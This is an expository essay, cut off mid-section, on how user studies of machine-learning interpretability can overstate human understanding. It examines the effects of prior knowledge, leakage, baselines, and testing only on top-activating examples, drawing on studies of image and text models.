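# How human-subject studies of interpretability can overstate understanding

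## What a human-subject study of interpretability claims to show

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks learn and why they produce the outputs they do. People choose the procedure that trains a network, but the procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine the network's behavior, and nobody can tell what that behavior will be just by reading the numbers. Researchers have devised many ways to describe a network's workings to people. A human-subject study of interpretability, or user study, tests whether such a description works. Participants look at the description and then answer questions about the model or rate what they saw, and the researchers turn the answers into a score. Researchers and their readers often conclude from a high score that people understand the model, but that conclusion goes well beyond what the score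 measures.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation, in terms a human can understand, of how a machine learning model reasons, functions or behaves. It can be a heatmap highlighting the parts of a photograph that mattered most to a prediction, a set of example images, or a sentence in plain English. Explanations can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the whole model.

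Some explanations concern a single unit inside a network, which can be a neuron, a channel or a learned direction. Researchers can measure the unit's activation, a number, on any input, and they often hypothesize that it signals the presence of some feature, such as a striped texture. To find out which feature, they run a large set of images through the network and pick out the top-activating examples, the images on which the unit's activation is highest. They can also generate an artificial image by adjusting its pixels until the activation is very high, a technique called feature visualization. If all the resulting pictures contain stripes, researchers may conclude that the unit detects stripes.

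### One trial, step by step

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people can interpret units from nine image-recognition networks. It adapted its trial from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). The participant, a worker on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, sees eighteen reference images that serve as the explanation of a unit. The nine on the right activate the unit very strongly, and the nine on the left activate it least. Between them are two more photographs, the query images, and the participant has to pick the one that activates the unit more. She clicks a number from one to three next to her choice to show how confident she is, and then learns whether she was right.

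Each participant did at least five practice trials and then forty real ones, with five very easy trials mixed in to catch people who were not paying attention. Thirty people judged each unit. Zimmermann and colleagues call the share of correct answers the unit's "interpretability score". Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

A score of 0.9 would mean that people looking at these eighteen images picked the right one of two photographs nine times in ten. They did not have to name the feature or say what the unit contributes to the network's final answer.

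This trial is an example of forward simulation, in which a person predicts a model's output, or a unit's activation, on a given input. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) introduced the term in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* and stressed that the right answer is whatever the model outputs, even when the model is wrong. A participant who reads a film review must therefore predict whether the model will label it positive, not whether it is positive.

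They also proposed counterfactual simulation, in which the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says how the input would have to change for the output to change. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned this into a prediction task because it is easier to run at scale than a task that calls for creative answers. Their participants saw an original input with its output and explanation, then predicted the model's output on an edited version. Later uses of the term usually refer to something like this prediction task.

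A score on either test means little without a baseline condition, the same test without the explanation, because people can often predict a model to some extent unaided. Hase and Bansal built the comparison into their forward test in four phases. Participants first studied sixteen examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions. They then predicted the model's output on new inputs. After that they returned to the same sixteen examples, now with explanations, and finally predicted the new inputs again. The change in accuracy between the two rounds of prediction is the estimate of what the explanations added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, recommend essentially this quantity and call it explanation utility:

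explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Both probabilities are for held-out inputs, which the participants have not studied. If participants predict 75 percent of outputs correctly with the explanation and 70 percent without it, the explanation's utility is five percentage points.

Hase and Bansal added three more controls. They kept the explained examples separate from the test inputs, because many explanations give away the model's answer on the input they explain. They balanced inputs the model got right with inputs it got wrong, so that participants could not succeed just by giving the true label. They also required participants to make a prediction on every input, because otherwise a method that explains only a few special cases would look better than it is.

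### Three kinds of evaluation, and how rarely people take part

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations of explanations by who takes part and what they do, and later work still uses their scheme. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and the researchers check whether the explanations lead to better diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing this improvement with how much another human's explanations would have helped. Such experiments are slow and expensive, but they test what the system was built to do.

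A human-grounded evaluation tests lay people on a simplified task that is supposed to keep the essence of the real one. The task can be forward simulation, counterfactual simulation, or a simpler exercise in which participants see two explanations and choose the better one. Lay participants are cheaper and easier to find, and researchers can control the difficulty of the task. The trial with the eighteen reference images is a human-grounded evaluation.

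A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a formal property of the explanation or the model, such as how few features it uses, and treat that as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated that type of model.

The three parts of the scheme depend on one another, though they are sometimes read as independent options. A simplified task is informative about a real one only if it keeps what makes the real one hard, and a formal property is informative only if it tracks how people perform. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed both links among the field's open problems.

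In practice, most researchers don't test their explanation methods with people. Nauta and colleagues reviewed explainable AI papers published at twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced a method, one in five evaluated it with users, while one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that look reasonable. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found user studies in 11 percent of them and new methods in 77 percent. The 11 percent is approximate because a language model did the counting, and its answers were checked against the researchers' own on a sample of only 25, where they matched 88 percent of the time. The 617 papers also exclude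 those from human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched a large publication database and found 18,254 papers with keywords about explainable AI. Only 253 of these also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the total, had tested anything on people. This figure is closer to a lower bound than an estimate, because the search misses user studies that don't use one of the phrases in the title or abstract, and the total includes papers that propose no explanation method. Suh and colleagues respond that even a tenfold error would only raise the share to 7 percent. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not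 report how many people took part.

These counts cover different years and venues, so they do not show a trend. But even in the count with the most user testing, four in five new methods were not tested on users. Practice outside published papers looks similar. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, asking each about a recent project that used explanations, and only four (about 12 percent) had run a user study. Because there are so few studies, how people interpret each one matters a good deal.

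### Four things called understanding

Most researchers in the field agree that explanations are meant to produce understanding. They agree much less on what understanding is, and use the word for at least four different things. According to *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), they know little about how to conceptualize or measure it.

One claim is that participants can predict the model, which simulation tests measure directly. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe accuracy in forward simulation as a proxy for understanding, on the grounds that participants without relevant knowledge or visual intuition can beat chance only if they have understood something about the model's decision rule. That condition matters because someone who has noticed that a loan model rejects nearly every applicant can predict it very well without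 knowing why it rejects them.

A study may also claim to show that people can state the AI's rule. Baer and colleagues asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used in their own words, then compared the descriptions with the rule the researchers had built in. This ability is different from prediction. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that a person may observe a process and replicate it without understanding it, much as one can follow a recipe exactly and not know why the dough rises. A person may also know a rule and still misapply it to a difficult case.

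Perceived understanding is the feeling of understanding. Researchers usually measure it by asking participants how much they agree with statements about the explanation. The answers are evidence about the participants' opinions, but researchers need a separate test to find out whether those opinions match what the participants can do.

Finally, by "understanding" people may mean that someone can use the model well, by relying on it when it is right, overruling it when it is wrong, or repairing it. Barez and colleagues propose measuring repair as the share of model errors that people fix with the explanation minus the share they fix without it.

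Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, argue that the field should define understanding through abilities of this sort. This has the advantage of making researchers say which ability they tested. Baer and colleagues follow this approach, counting successful prediction as evidence of understanding without claiming that any single ability captures all of it. Researchers need to be equally careful about the scope of what a person understands. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, borrows a distinction from epistemology between understanding why something happened and understanding an object as a whole. For example, a participant may know exactly why a model refused one loan but have little idea how it treats other applicants.

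Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. An "interpretability score" is the share of correct choices between two images, so its construct validity depends on how closely that share tracks understanding in the sense the reader has in mind. Zimmermann and colleagues are careful to write that they quantify "one form" of interpretability, but that qualifier is easily lost when others cite the result.

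### From the score to the claim

Suppose participants in a study see explanations of a model and then answer 80 percent of the questions about it correctly, and the researchers conclude that people understand the model. Inferring this from their score requires five premises.

1. The explanation caused the score. If participants could have answered just as well from what they already knew, the researchers credit the explanation with knowledge that it did not supply.
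2. The test items represent the model's behavior. If the researchers test only the inputs on which the model or unit behaves most clearly, participants will score higher than they would on ordinary inputs.
3. The participants represent the intended users. If the participants know less than the users do, an explanation can raise their scores by telling them things that would be no news to the users.
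4. The measure captures understanding and not its appearance. If the researchers ask only how clear or convincing an explanation was, a fluent explanation that misdescribes the model can score as high as an accurate one.
5. What participants show in the test carries over to the actual task. If the actual task is to notice the rare case in which the model is wrong, people who did well at predicting its typical outputs may still miss that case.

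Not every claim needs all five premises. Zimmermann and colleagues wanted to compare nine networks with one another, and an advantage that raises all nine scores equally does little harm to that comparison unless the scores cluster near the maximum. But the claim that people understand a model depends on how high the score is, so the same advantage introduces an error. A claim only about what crowdworkers can do in a laboratory task, not about doctors or engineers, does not need premises 3 and 5.

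Studies can also underestimate how useful a method is, because bored or hurried participants may score lower than motivated users would, and a test may be harder than the job it stands for. Still, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, think overestimation is more common. They require a study meant to show real-world usefulness to have the real task with the measures of success that matter in it, real data, real users, and a design and sample that can isolate what the explanation added. In their view, existing studies violate at least one of these requirements, and even the more rigorous experiments in real settings have flaws that generally lead researchers to overestimate a method's usefulness. They argue this from examples, not a systematic count, so "generally" is an informed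 judgment. It is plausible, though, because researchers usually simplify an experiment by removing some difficulty, often one that users will face.

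## Correct answers that come from prior knowledge

Most models in user studies do tasks that people can do themselves, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or which animal is in a photograph. A participant asked to predict such a model's output can do the task herself and give her own answer. Because she and the model are both usually right, her predictions will usually be correct even if she never looks at the explanation. Premise 1 then fails, because her score comes from knowledge she had before the study.

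Suppose a model sorts reviews into two classes and gets 90 percent of them right. A participant ignores the explanation and gives the true label, which she knows 95 percent of the time. Her answer matches the model's when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the share of reviews on which they match is

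0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

So she predicts the model correctly 86 percent of the time, and all she needs to know about it is that it is usually right. If *a* is the model's accuracy and *h* is hers, the general formula is

agreement = 0.5 + 2 (*a* − 0.5)(*h* − 0.5)

Her advantage over guessing disappears if either accuracy falls to 50 percent. Researchers can't remove her knowledge of what a positive review looks like, but they can set the model's accuracy on the test by choosing the reviews. If they choose equal numbers of reviews that the model gets right and wrong, *a* becomes 0.5 and she matches the model on 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 50 percent of them. To do better, she has to know something about when the model goes wrong.

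Balancing the items this way also makes learning easier to detect. Suppose an explanation increases the share of the model's errors she anticipates from 5 to 40 percent and changes nothing else. Her score on ordinary items rises from 86 to 89.5 percent, which a small study could easily miss. On balanced items it rises from 50 to 67.5 percent. The balanced score no longer estimates how well she would predict the model in everyday use, but researchers can recover that estimate by scoring the two kinds of items separately and weighting each score by how often that kind of item occurs in practice.

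The 50 percent figure holds only if her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and often they won't be, because a sarcastic review can fool both. If all of her mistakes fell on reviews that the model also got wrong, she would match it on 75 percent of balanced items while still ignoring the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with language models standing in for human participants. On several datasets with balanced items, the stand-ins scored above 70 percent without explanations, and adding explanations changed their answers little.

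### Leakage and the four controls

A participant can also answer correctly without learning anything if the explanation reveals the output, a problem called leakage. For example, LIME, a popular method that approximates a model's behavior around one input with a simpler model, can display a predicted probability for each class. Anyone who sees "positive: 0.93" can predict the output. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, an "explanation" that only encodes the model's answer. Participants who saw it during the test would score perfectly without learning anything about how the model works.

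Leakage can be less obvious. If the highlighted word in a review is "dreadful", most people will guess that the model called the review negative, and they will usually be right. Their guess relies on prior knowledge as well as the leak, since someone who couldn't read English would learn nothing from the highlight.

The four controls that Hase and Bansal used deal with these problems. Keeping the explained items separate from the test items prevents leakage, but participants then have to remember what they learned, and a useful explanation may look useless if they forget it. Colin and colleagues therefore let participants look back at the training examples during the test.

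The baseline condition doesn't detect leakage, because a leaky explanation can raise scores by a large amount and researchers might mistake the gain for learning. The comparison can also mislead if the same people take the test first without explanations and then with them, because they may improve through practice. Colin and colleagues criticize earlier work for this design and assign each participant to only one condition.

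Researchers need a baseline condition even when they balance the items by model correctness, as the example of shared mistakes shows. The baseline condition measures how much prior knowledge contributes, and balancing reduces that contribution so that an explanation has more room to show an effect. In the example with ordinary items, a participant who starts at 86 percent can gain at most 14 percentage points.

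Requiring participants to answer every item matters most for methods whose rules cover few inputs, such as "if the review contains the word 'masterpiece', the model says positive". Suppose a rule covers one input in ten, and participants predict the model's output on those inputs with 95 percent accuracy. They score 95 percent if they can skip the other inputs, but 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 54.5 percent if they have to guess on them. The lower score is a much better measure of how well they can predict the model.

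### A task that people are bad at

Researchers can also reduce the influence of prior knowledge by choosing a task on which people have little of it. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) used models that tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People get about 60 percent right, a little better than guessing, while the two models got 88 and 90 percent. One was a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, and the other was based on BERT, a neural network for text. Arora and colleagues chose this task partly because the models rely on subtle and possibly counterintuitive cues, so participants would have few preconceptions to confuse with what they learned.

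The 173 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each spent 90 minutes on twenty training reviews and ten test reviews. For each review, they guessed whether the model had classified it as genuine or fake. They then had up to three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence, which they could watch change as they typed. Their edits could not change the experience the review described. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but they could not add a complaint about the staff. During training, most groups saw words highlighted by an explanation method after guessing, while control groups saw no highlights. No group saw explanations on the test reviews. One test review followed every two training reviews, so that participants would have less time to forget.

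No explanation reliably helped people predict either model. For the BERT model, participants without explanations guessed right 57 percent of the time, and the averages for the four groups with explanations ranged from 56 to 61 percent. For logistic regression, participants guessed right 53 percent of the time without explanations and 55 percent with them. According to the formula above, a person who is right about 60 percent of reviews and simply gives her own opinion should match a model with 90 percent accuracy about 58 percent of the time. So participants predicted the models about as well as if they had given their own opinions, even though they had tried out an average of more than two hundred versions of the reviews.

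Results varied more on the editing task, which depends less on knowing the true label. Someone who knows that a review is fake still doesn't know which words drive the model's answer. Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-weight model to imitate the BERT model and showed one group the simple model's twenty strongest words for each class, along with highlights based on its weights. On test reviews, when the words were no longer displayed, this group reversed the BERT model's answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the control group. LIME and integrated gradients, another common way of scoring words by importance, produced no reliable improvement on the test reviews. The word lists taught people something useful that the prediction test did not detect, so participants can learn something even when their prediction scores don't improve.

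The study also shows that results can depend on whether the explanation is still on the screen. During training, participants who saw the logistic regression's own word weights reversed 37 percent of its answers, compared with 8 percent for the control group. On test reviews, shown without highlights, the figures were 16 and 15 percent. If Arora and colleagues had only measured performance with the highlights visible, they would have reported that explanations more than quadrupled people's ability to manipulate the model. The highlights had guided the first group's edits, about 40 percent of which fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, twice the share expected by chance.

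### Comparing familiar and unfamiliar tasks

If prior knowledge matters this much, the same explanation methods should give different results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Colin and colleagues tested six heatmap methods on three image tasks. They recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and analyzed the 723 who passed their checks, about thirty for each condition in each task. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images and the model's answers, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted the model's answers on seven new images without heatmaps. To check whether any heatmap at all would make people pay more attention, one condition used heatmaps that marked visually striking regions and had nothing to do with the model.

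In the first task, a model told huskies from wolves using the background, such as snow or grass, rather than the animal. In the second, a model sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. In the third, a model often confused two kinds of fox. Because participants might recognize the animals, Colin and colleagues chose husky and fox images so that the model was right as often as it was wrong. They didn't do this for the leaf images because they didn't expect people on Mechanical Turk to be botanists.

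| Task | Accuracy in the last round without heatmaps | Highest accuracy in the last round with heatmaps | Did any method help reliably? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 63% | 84% | Yes, three of six |
| Leaves | 79% | 86% | Yes, three of six |
| Foxes | 59% | 63% | No |

People who never saw a heatmap got 79 percent on the leaves, so the best method added about 8 points there and about 21 points on the huskies. Without these baselines, a reader would conclude from the heatmap scores that people understood the leaf model at least as well as the husky model. The leaf result also shows that people can do well without an explanation even when they start with little knowledge. Fifteen examples with the model's answers taught many of them to tell the two families apart, which was enough to predict the model if it was usually right.

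The larger gain on the huskies makes sense if explanations work by drawing on what people know. When a heatmap highlights the snow behind a dog, a participant recognizes snow, knows that it isn't part of a wolf, and has a rule she can apply to the next photograph. A heatmap on a leaf highlights veins she has no words for. But the three tasks differed in much more than familiarity, including the models and the balancing, and the heatmaps failed on the foxes even though foxes are familiar animals. Colin and colleagues think this happened because heatmaps show which part of the image the model uses but not what it detects there. Knowing that the ears matter doesn't help much if both foxes' ears look alike.

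Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, mainly compared a more familiar task with a less familiar one. They had 782 people predict whether a defendant would reoffend and 561 people predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83 percent of participants said they knew more about the first task. In the main experiments, participants made a prediction for each of 32 cases, saw the model's prediction, and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw one of four kinds: how important each feature was overall, how much each feature pushed a given prediction up or down, similar past cases, or changes to the case that would have reversed the prediction. Afterwards, participants answered factual questions about the model and questions about how well they felt they understood it.

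Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognize when it was uncertain, and trust it only when it was right. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that many explanations achieved none of these goals on the forest task. On the reoffending task, showing how much each feature pushed the prediction achieved more of them than other kinds of explanation. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a longer version with three experiments, reaches the same conclusion and finds that the result on the more familiar task held even for a more complex model.

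These experiments compare two tasks, so something other than familiarity could explain the difference. Familiarity was also self-reported, and many people feel they know what makes someone reoffend without having evidence for it. Still, a researcher who had tested only the reoffending task would have formed a much more favorable view of these explanations than one who had tested only the forest task.

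### What an explanation can teach someone who knows nothing

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a formal argument for why prior knowledge makes such a difference. They separate three things that a person might understand about an input *X*. One is the true label, *f*(*X*). Another is the model's output, *g*(*X*). The last is whether the model is wrong:

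*z*(*X*) = 1 if *f*(*X*) ≠ *g*(*X*), and 0 otherwise

A person's intuitions, in this sense, are whatever she already knows or believes about the task. They may be mistaken, and they affect her guesses about all three.

Their first theorem concerns a person who hasn't seen the model's output. Explanation methods compute the explanation from the model, so it carries information about *g* that she can use to predict the output better, even if she has no intuitions about the task. The theorem shows only that this is possible for someone who reasons well with that information, not that real people will manage it.

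The second theorem concerns a person who has seen the model's output. If the explanation comes only from the model, it contains no information about the true label beyond what is already in the output. A person without intuitions therefore can't use it to find the right label or spot an error. The best she can do is accept the output, so she and the model together can't outperform the model alone.

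Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who doesn't understand any human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model puts texts containing that string of characters in the sports category, but it can't tell whether the model is right. A human reader who sees the model label a text "sports" because of the word "Chicago" can use what she knows about Chicago to suspect a mistake.

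Explanations need human intuitions to help people catch errors and make better decisions, but not necessarily to help them predict the model, so the common summary that explanations work only together with intuitions is too strong. The second theorem also assumes that the explanation carries no extra information about correctness. If the explanation included a confidence score and the alien knew that low scores had often gone with mistakes, it could identify the riskier answers without knowing any English. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such information, for example how often the model has been right when it relied on a given feature.

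They also describe how explanations can go beyond what people already know. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a sign that a review is fake, which surprises most people. This is because paid writers produced the fakes about hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of giving details about the neighborhood. A reader who works this out has learned something about fake reviews as well as about the model.

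To see how much intuitions affect people's responses, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to predict from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw a prediction and a highlighted feature, both made up by the researchers. For one group, the features were called "feature A" and "feature B", so that knowledge about education and income was little help. This group agreed with the predictions 71 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the group that saw the real names. The gap shows that people who can't judge an answer tend to accept it, though its size depends on how many predictions contradict what most people would expect, and the researchers chose to make that half.

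Among participants who saw the real names and thought education mattered more than age, agreement with the prediction was 91 percent when it matched their expectations and the explanation highlighted education. Agreement fell to 22 percent when the researchers reversed the prediction and still highlighted education, but only to 84 percent when they kept the expected prediction and highlighted age instead. Participants' own expectations about income therefore affected their answers much more than the explanation did. Chen and colleagues point out that the experiment does not directly test their theorems. It measures agreement with a prediction on the screen, not whether participants could predict the model's output without seeing it.

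The theorems matter for study design. To test whether an explanation teaches people about a model, researchers can remove prior knowledge, as Baer and colleagues deliberately did, since by the first theorem people can still learn without it. But researchers have to leave prior knowledge in if they want to test whether the explanation helps people catch mistakes, because it may not help them otherwise.

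### Familiar and unfamiliar units

Prior knowledge affects tests of single units differently. In the trial that Zimmermann and colleagues used, a participant who saw no reference images would not know which unit the question was about, so she should do little better than chance. When participants who see the images score well, the images are therefore the cause, but it is unclear how much the participants learned from them.

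Suppose a participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit, and all of them contain stripes. She thinks "stripes" after two or three, and can then choose between new photographs using what she has known about stripes since childhood. She needed the images only to work out which familiar concept to use. Her correct answers show that the unit's activation goes along with stripes in the test photographs, but not that she has noticed how the unit differs from her own idea of stripes. It might respond only to high-contrast stripes, or also to railings and piano keys. To find out whether she has noticed, researchers would need striped images that don't activate the unit, or images without stripes that do, for the same reason that they need items on which a model is wrong.

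A unit that responds to an unfamiliar concept is harder to learn about because the viewer has to work out the concept from the images alone. The concept may be a texture that nobody has named or a feature of tissue samples that only a pathologist would recognize. The leaf experiment suggests that people can sometimes work out a concept from a handful of examples, but its participants were predicting a choice between two plant families, which is probably easier than identifying what one of thousands of units responds to.

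An average over many units can hide how much worse participants do on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a study tests 100 units, of which 80 respond to familiar things and 20 do not. If participants are right 95 percent of the time on the familiar units and 55 percent of the time on the others, the average is 87 percent. Participants are barely better than chance on a fifth of the units, but a researcher looking at the average could easily report that people can interpret the network's units. If another researcher then used the method on a network trained on protein structures, where nearly every unit might be unfamiliar, 55 percent would be a better estimate of participants' accuracy than 87 percent. Researchers can avoid this problem by having people rate how familiar each concept is and reporting the scores for familiar and unfamiliar concepts separately.

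People may also need the most help with the unfamiliar units. If a unit responds to dogs, someone looking at its top images will probably work that out without a special method. Interpretability could be more useful where a network has picked up on something that people haven't thought of, and a high average score over mostly familiar concepts is very weak evidence of how well a method works in those cases.

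### When relying on prior knowledge is part of understanding

One could object that this standard is impossible to meet, because people always understand new things in terms of old ones. The sentence "this unit detects stripes" only helps someone who knows what stripes are, and it would be strange to count that knowledge against them. Similarly, a doctor needs her medical training to realize that something is wrong when a model bases its diagnosis on a label in the corner of an X-ray. If researchers removed everything participants knew, they would be testing how well explanations work for Chen and colleagues' alien rather than for people.

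The objection is correct that prior knowledge isn't a problem in itself. It's a problem when participants use it to answer without the explanation, but not when they use it to interpret the explanation, as they did in the husky experiment. Participants already knew what snow looked like, so once they learned from the heatmaps that the model was using it, they could apply that rule to new photographs. On balanced items in the last round, participants without heatmaps scored 63 percent and those with the best heatmaps scored 84 percent. It's reasonable to call this understanding, at least of that one rule.

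The participant who matched a model on 86 percent of reviews used her knowledge in the second way. Her answers would have been the same if the researchers had shown her explanations of a different model, or random highlights. Researchers can check for this by giving some participants explanations unrelated to the model, as Colin and colleagues did. On the husky task, people who saw the unrelated heatmaps scored slightly below those who saw none, so the gain from the best methods can't have come from extra attention alone.

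Even when participants use their prior knowledge to interpret an explanation, the result applies only to people who have that knowledge. An X-ray label would mean something to a radiologist but perhaps nothing to a patient, so a study with radiologists can't show that the label would help patients.

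## Testing only on the inputs that activate a unit most

A unit's top-activating examples are a tiny and unusual sample of the inputs a network processes. Researchers often use such examples twice, first to explain the unit and then to test whether people understand the explanation. Participants in such a test never have to predict what the unit does on ordinary inputs. Their scores may accurately measure how well they recognize extreme inputs, but premise 2 fails if researchers take the scores as a measure of how well participants understand the unit.

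### A test designed to be easy

Borowski and colleagues designed the trial with the eighteen reference images to measure how much feature visualizations help people. They used units from GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, and ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each activated a given unit. The correct query image came from ranks 91 to 110, about the top 0.2 percent. The other query image was one of the twenty that activated the unit least.

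Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82 percent of the time when the reference images were feature visualizations, and 92 percent of the time when they were photographs. Without reference images they did little better than chance.

Borowski and colleagues deliberately chose query images with extreme activations, to approximate an upper bound on how much the reference images could help participants. They warn that the results may not hold for queries with less extreme activations, which they planned to study next. Citing the 92 percent as a measure of how well people can predict the network's units therefore mistakes an upper bound for a typical value.

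They also consider the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage as reference images because the queries are highly activating photographs too. They reply that people mainly need to know how units behave on natural inputs. This is a good reason to test people on photographs, but it doesn't justify testing them only on extreme ones, since most natural inputs fall between the extremes.

Two other results seem reassuring. In a second experiment with 23 people, the ten who were familiar with this kind of network did no better than the rest, which suggests that the task doesn't require expertise. In the first experiment, participants scored only slightly higher on nine units the researchers had picked as interpretable than on 36 units chosen at random. The difference was not statistically significant, so the attractive examples in publications may be more representative than critics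 feared.

But both results are failures to find a difference in small samples. An easy test also makes differences harder to find. If lay people already choose correctly nine times in ten, experts can gain at most ten percentage points, and hand-picked units can't do much better than random ones. Participants who saw the same arrangement of feature visualizations scored 82 percent in the first experiment and 72 percent in the second, which used different units and mostly different kinds of participants. Experts might well do better on harder queries, but these experiments can't show whether they would.

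Borowski and colleagues add that they were often surprised when participants identified the correct image, and that they don't know what cues the participants used.

### Covering part of the image

If all the reference images show dogs' faces, the unit might respond to the whole face, the eyes or the fur. A participant who believed any of these would choose the photograph of a dog.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people can tell such possibilities apart. Each participant saw nine reference images and a photograph that strongly activated the unit. Below the photograph were two copies of it, each with a square patch covering a different spot. The researchers had tried every patch position and kept the two that lowered the activation most and least. The participant had to pick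 the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knew that the unit responds to eyes could pick the copy in which the eyes were visible.

The study compared five groups of fifty people on Mechanical Turk. Participants without reference images were right 60 percent of the time, and those who saw feature visualizations were right 67 percent of the time. The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and feature visualizations, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch, and all three scored 66 or 67 percent. The reference images added about seven percentage points, whereas photographs had added about forty in the earlier test.

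People can score 60 percent without knowing anything about the unit because photographs usually have a main subject, and units often respond to it. Zimmermann and colleagues tested simple rules for choosing an answer. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is visible gave 63 percent, and so did always choosing the copy whose patch covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky. People who saw the best explanations scored about four points higher than these rules.

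Inattention probably doesn't explain the low scores. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, completed all the trials and scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers. The change from a laboratory to an online platform is also unlikely to be the cause. When the researchers repeated part of the earlier experiment on Mechanical Turk, they again found that photographs helped more than feature visualizations.

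The patches may have made the task harder than necessary. They were all the same size and shape, so they couldn't always cover exactly the part of the image that mattered. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two patches' effects on the unit differed more, so some trials were hard because there was little difference to notice. Still, every photograph in the test activated the unit very strongly. People therefore have trouble explaining a unit's behavior even on its top-activating examples.

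### Slightly less extreme images

In the 2023 study of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also ran the original trial with less extreme query images on two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on a much larger set of images. The queries came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations, while the reference images still came from the top. An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99 percent of images do, so it is still far from typical.

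With the original queries and photographs as references, participants scored around 80 percent on all nine networks. Accuracy fell sharply when the queries came from the 99th percentile, and it kept falling as they became less extreme. When the references were feature visualizations, participants were already close to chance at the 99th percentile. The 80 percent figure alone doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls on less extreme queries.

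The easy test also poorly predicted which units people would find hard. Some units with high scores on the original queries kept them when the queries became less extreme and others didn't, so researchers can't assume that people understand the highest-scoring units best.

Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether the harder test was fair. If a unit's activations had a separate peak at the top of their range, produced by a different kind of image from the rest, participants could learn nothing about the queries from the reference images. The researchers found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so they expect the unit to behave similarly on both sets of images.

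This makes the worry less serious but doesn't remove it, because a unit could respond strongly to one thing and moderately to another without a gap in its activations. Even then, the top-activating examples would be an incomplete explanation of the unit, and participants who learned only from them still wouldn't understand it. The objection would give a different reason for the low scores, but the high scores would be no more representative.

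The two queries in a harder trial also have closer activations, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from small differences that no short description of the unit would capture. The experiment can't separate this from a lack of understanding, but it does show that people who pass the easy test often can't rank less extreme images.

The more recent *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a score that replaces participants with a model of how similar two images look, and reports that it correlates highly with human results. Researchers can use it to test far more units than people could judge. But the automated task still matches strongly activating queries to strongly activating explanations, so a high score doesn't show that the explanations account for weaker activations.

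### One neuron, three meanings

A unit's top-activating examples also depend on which collection of inputs researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that changing the collection can change what a unit seems to mean. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and recorded the activations of the neurons in its last layer. The collections were Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random selection from Wikipedia, and online novels.

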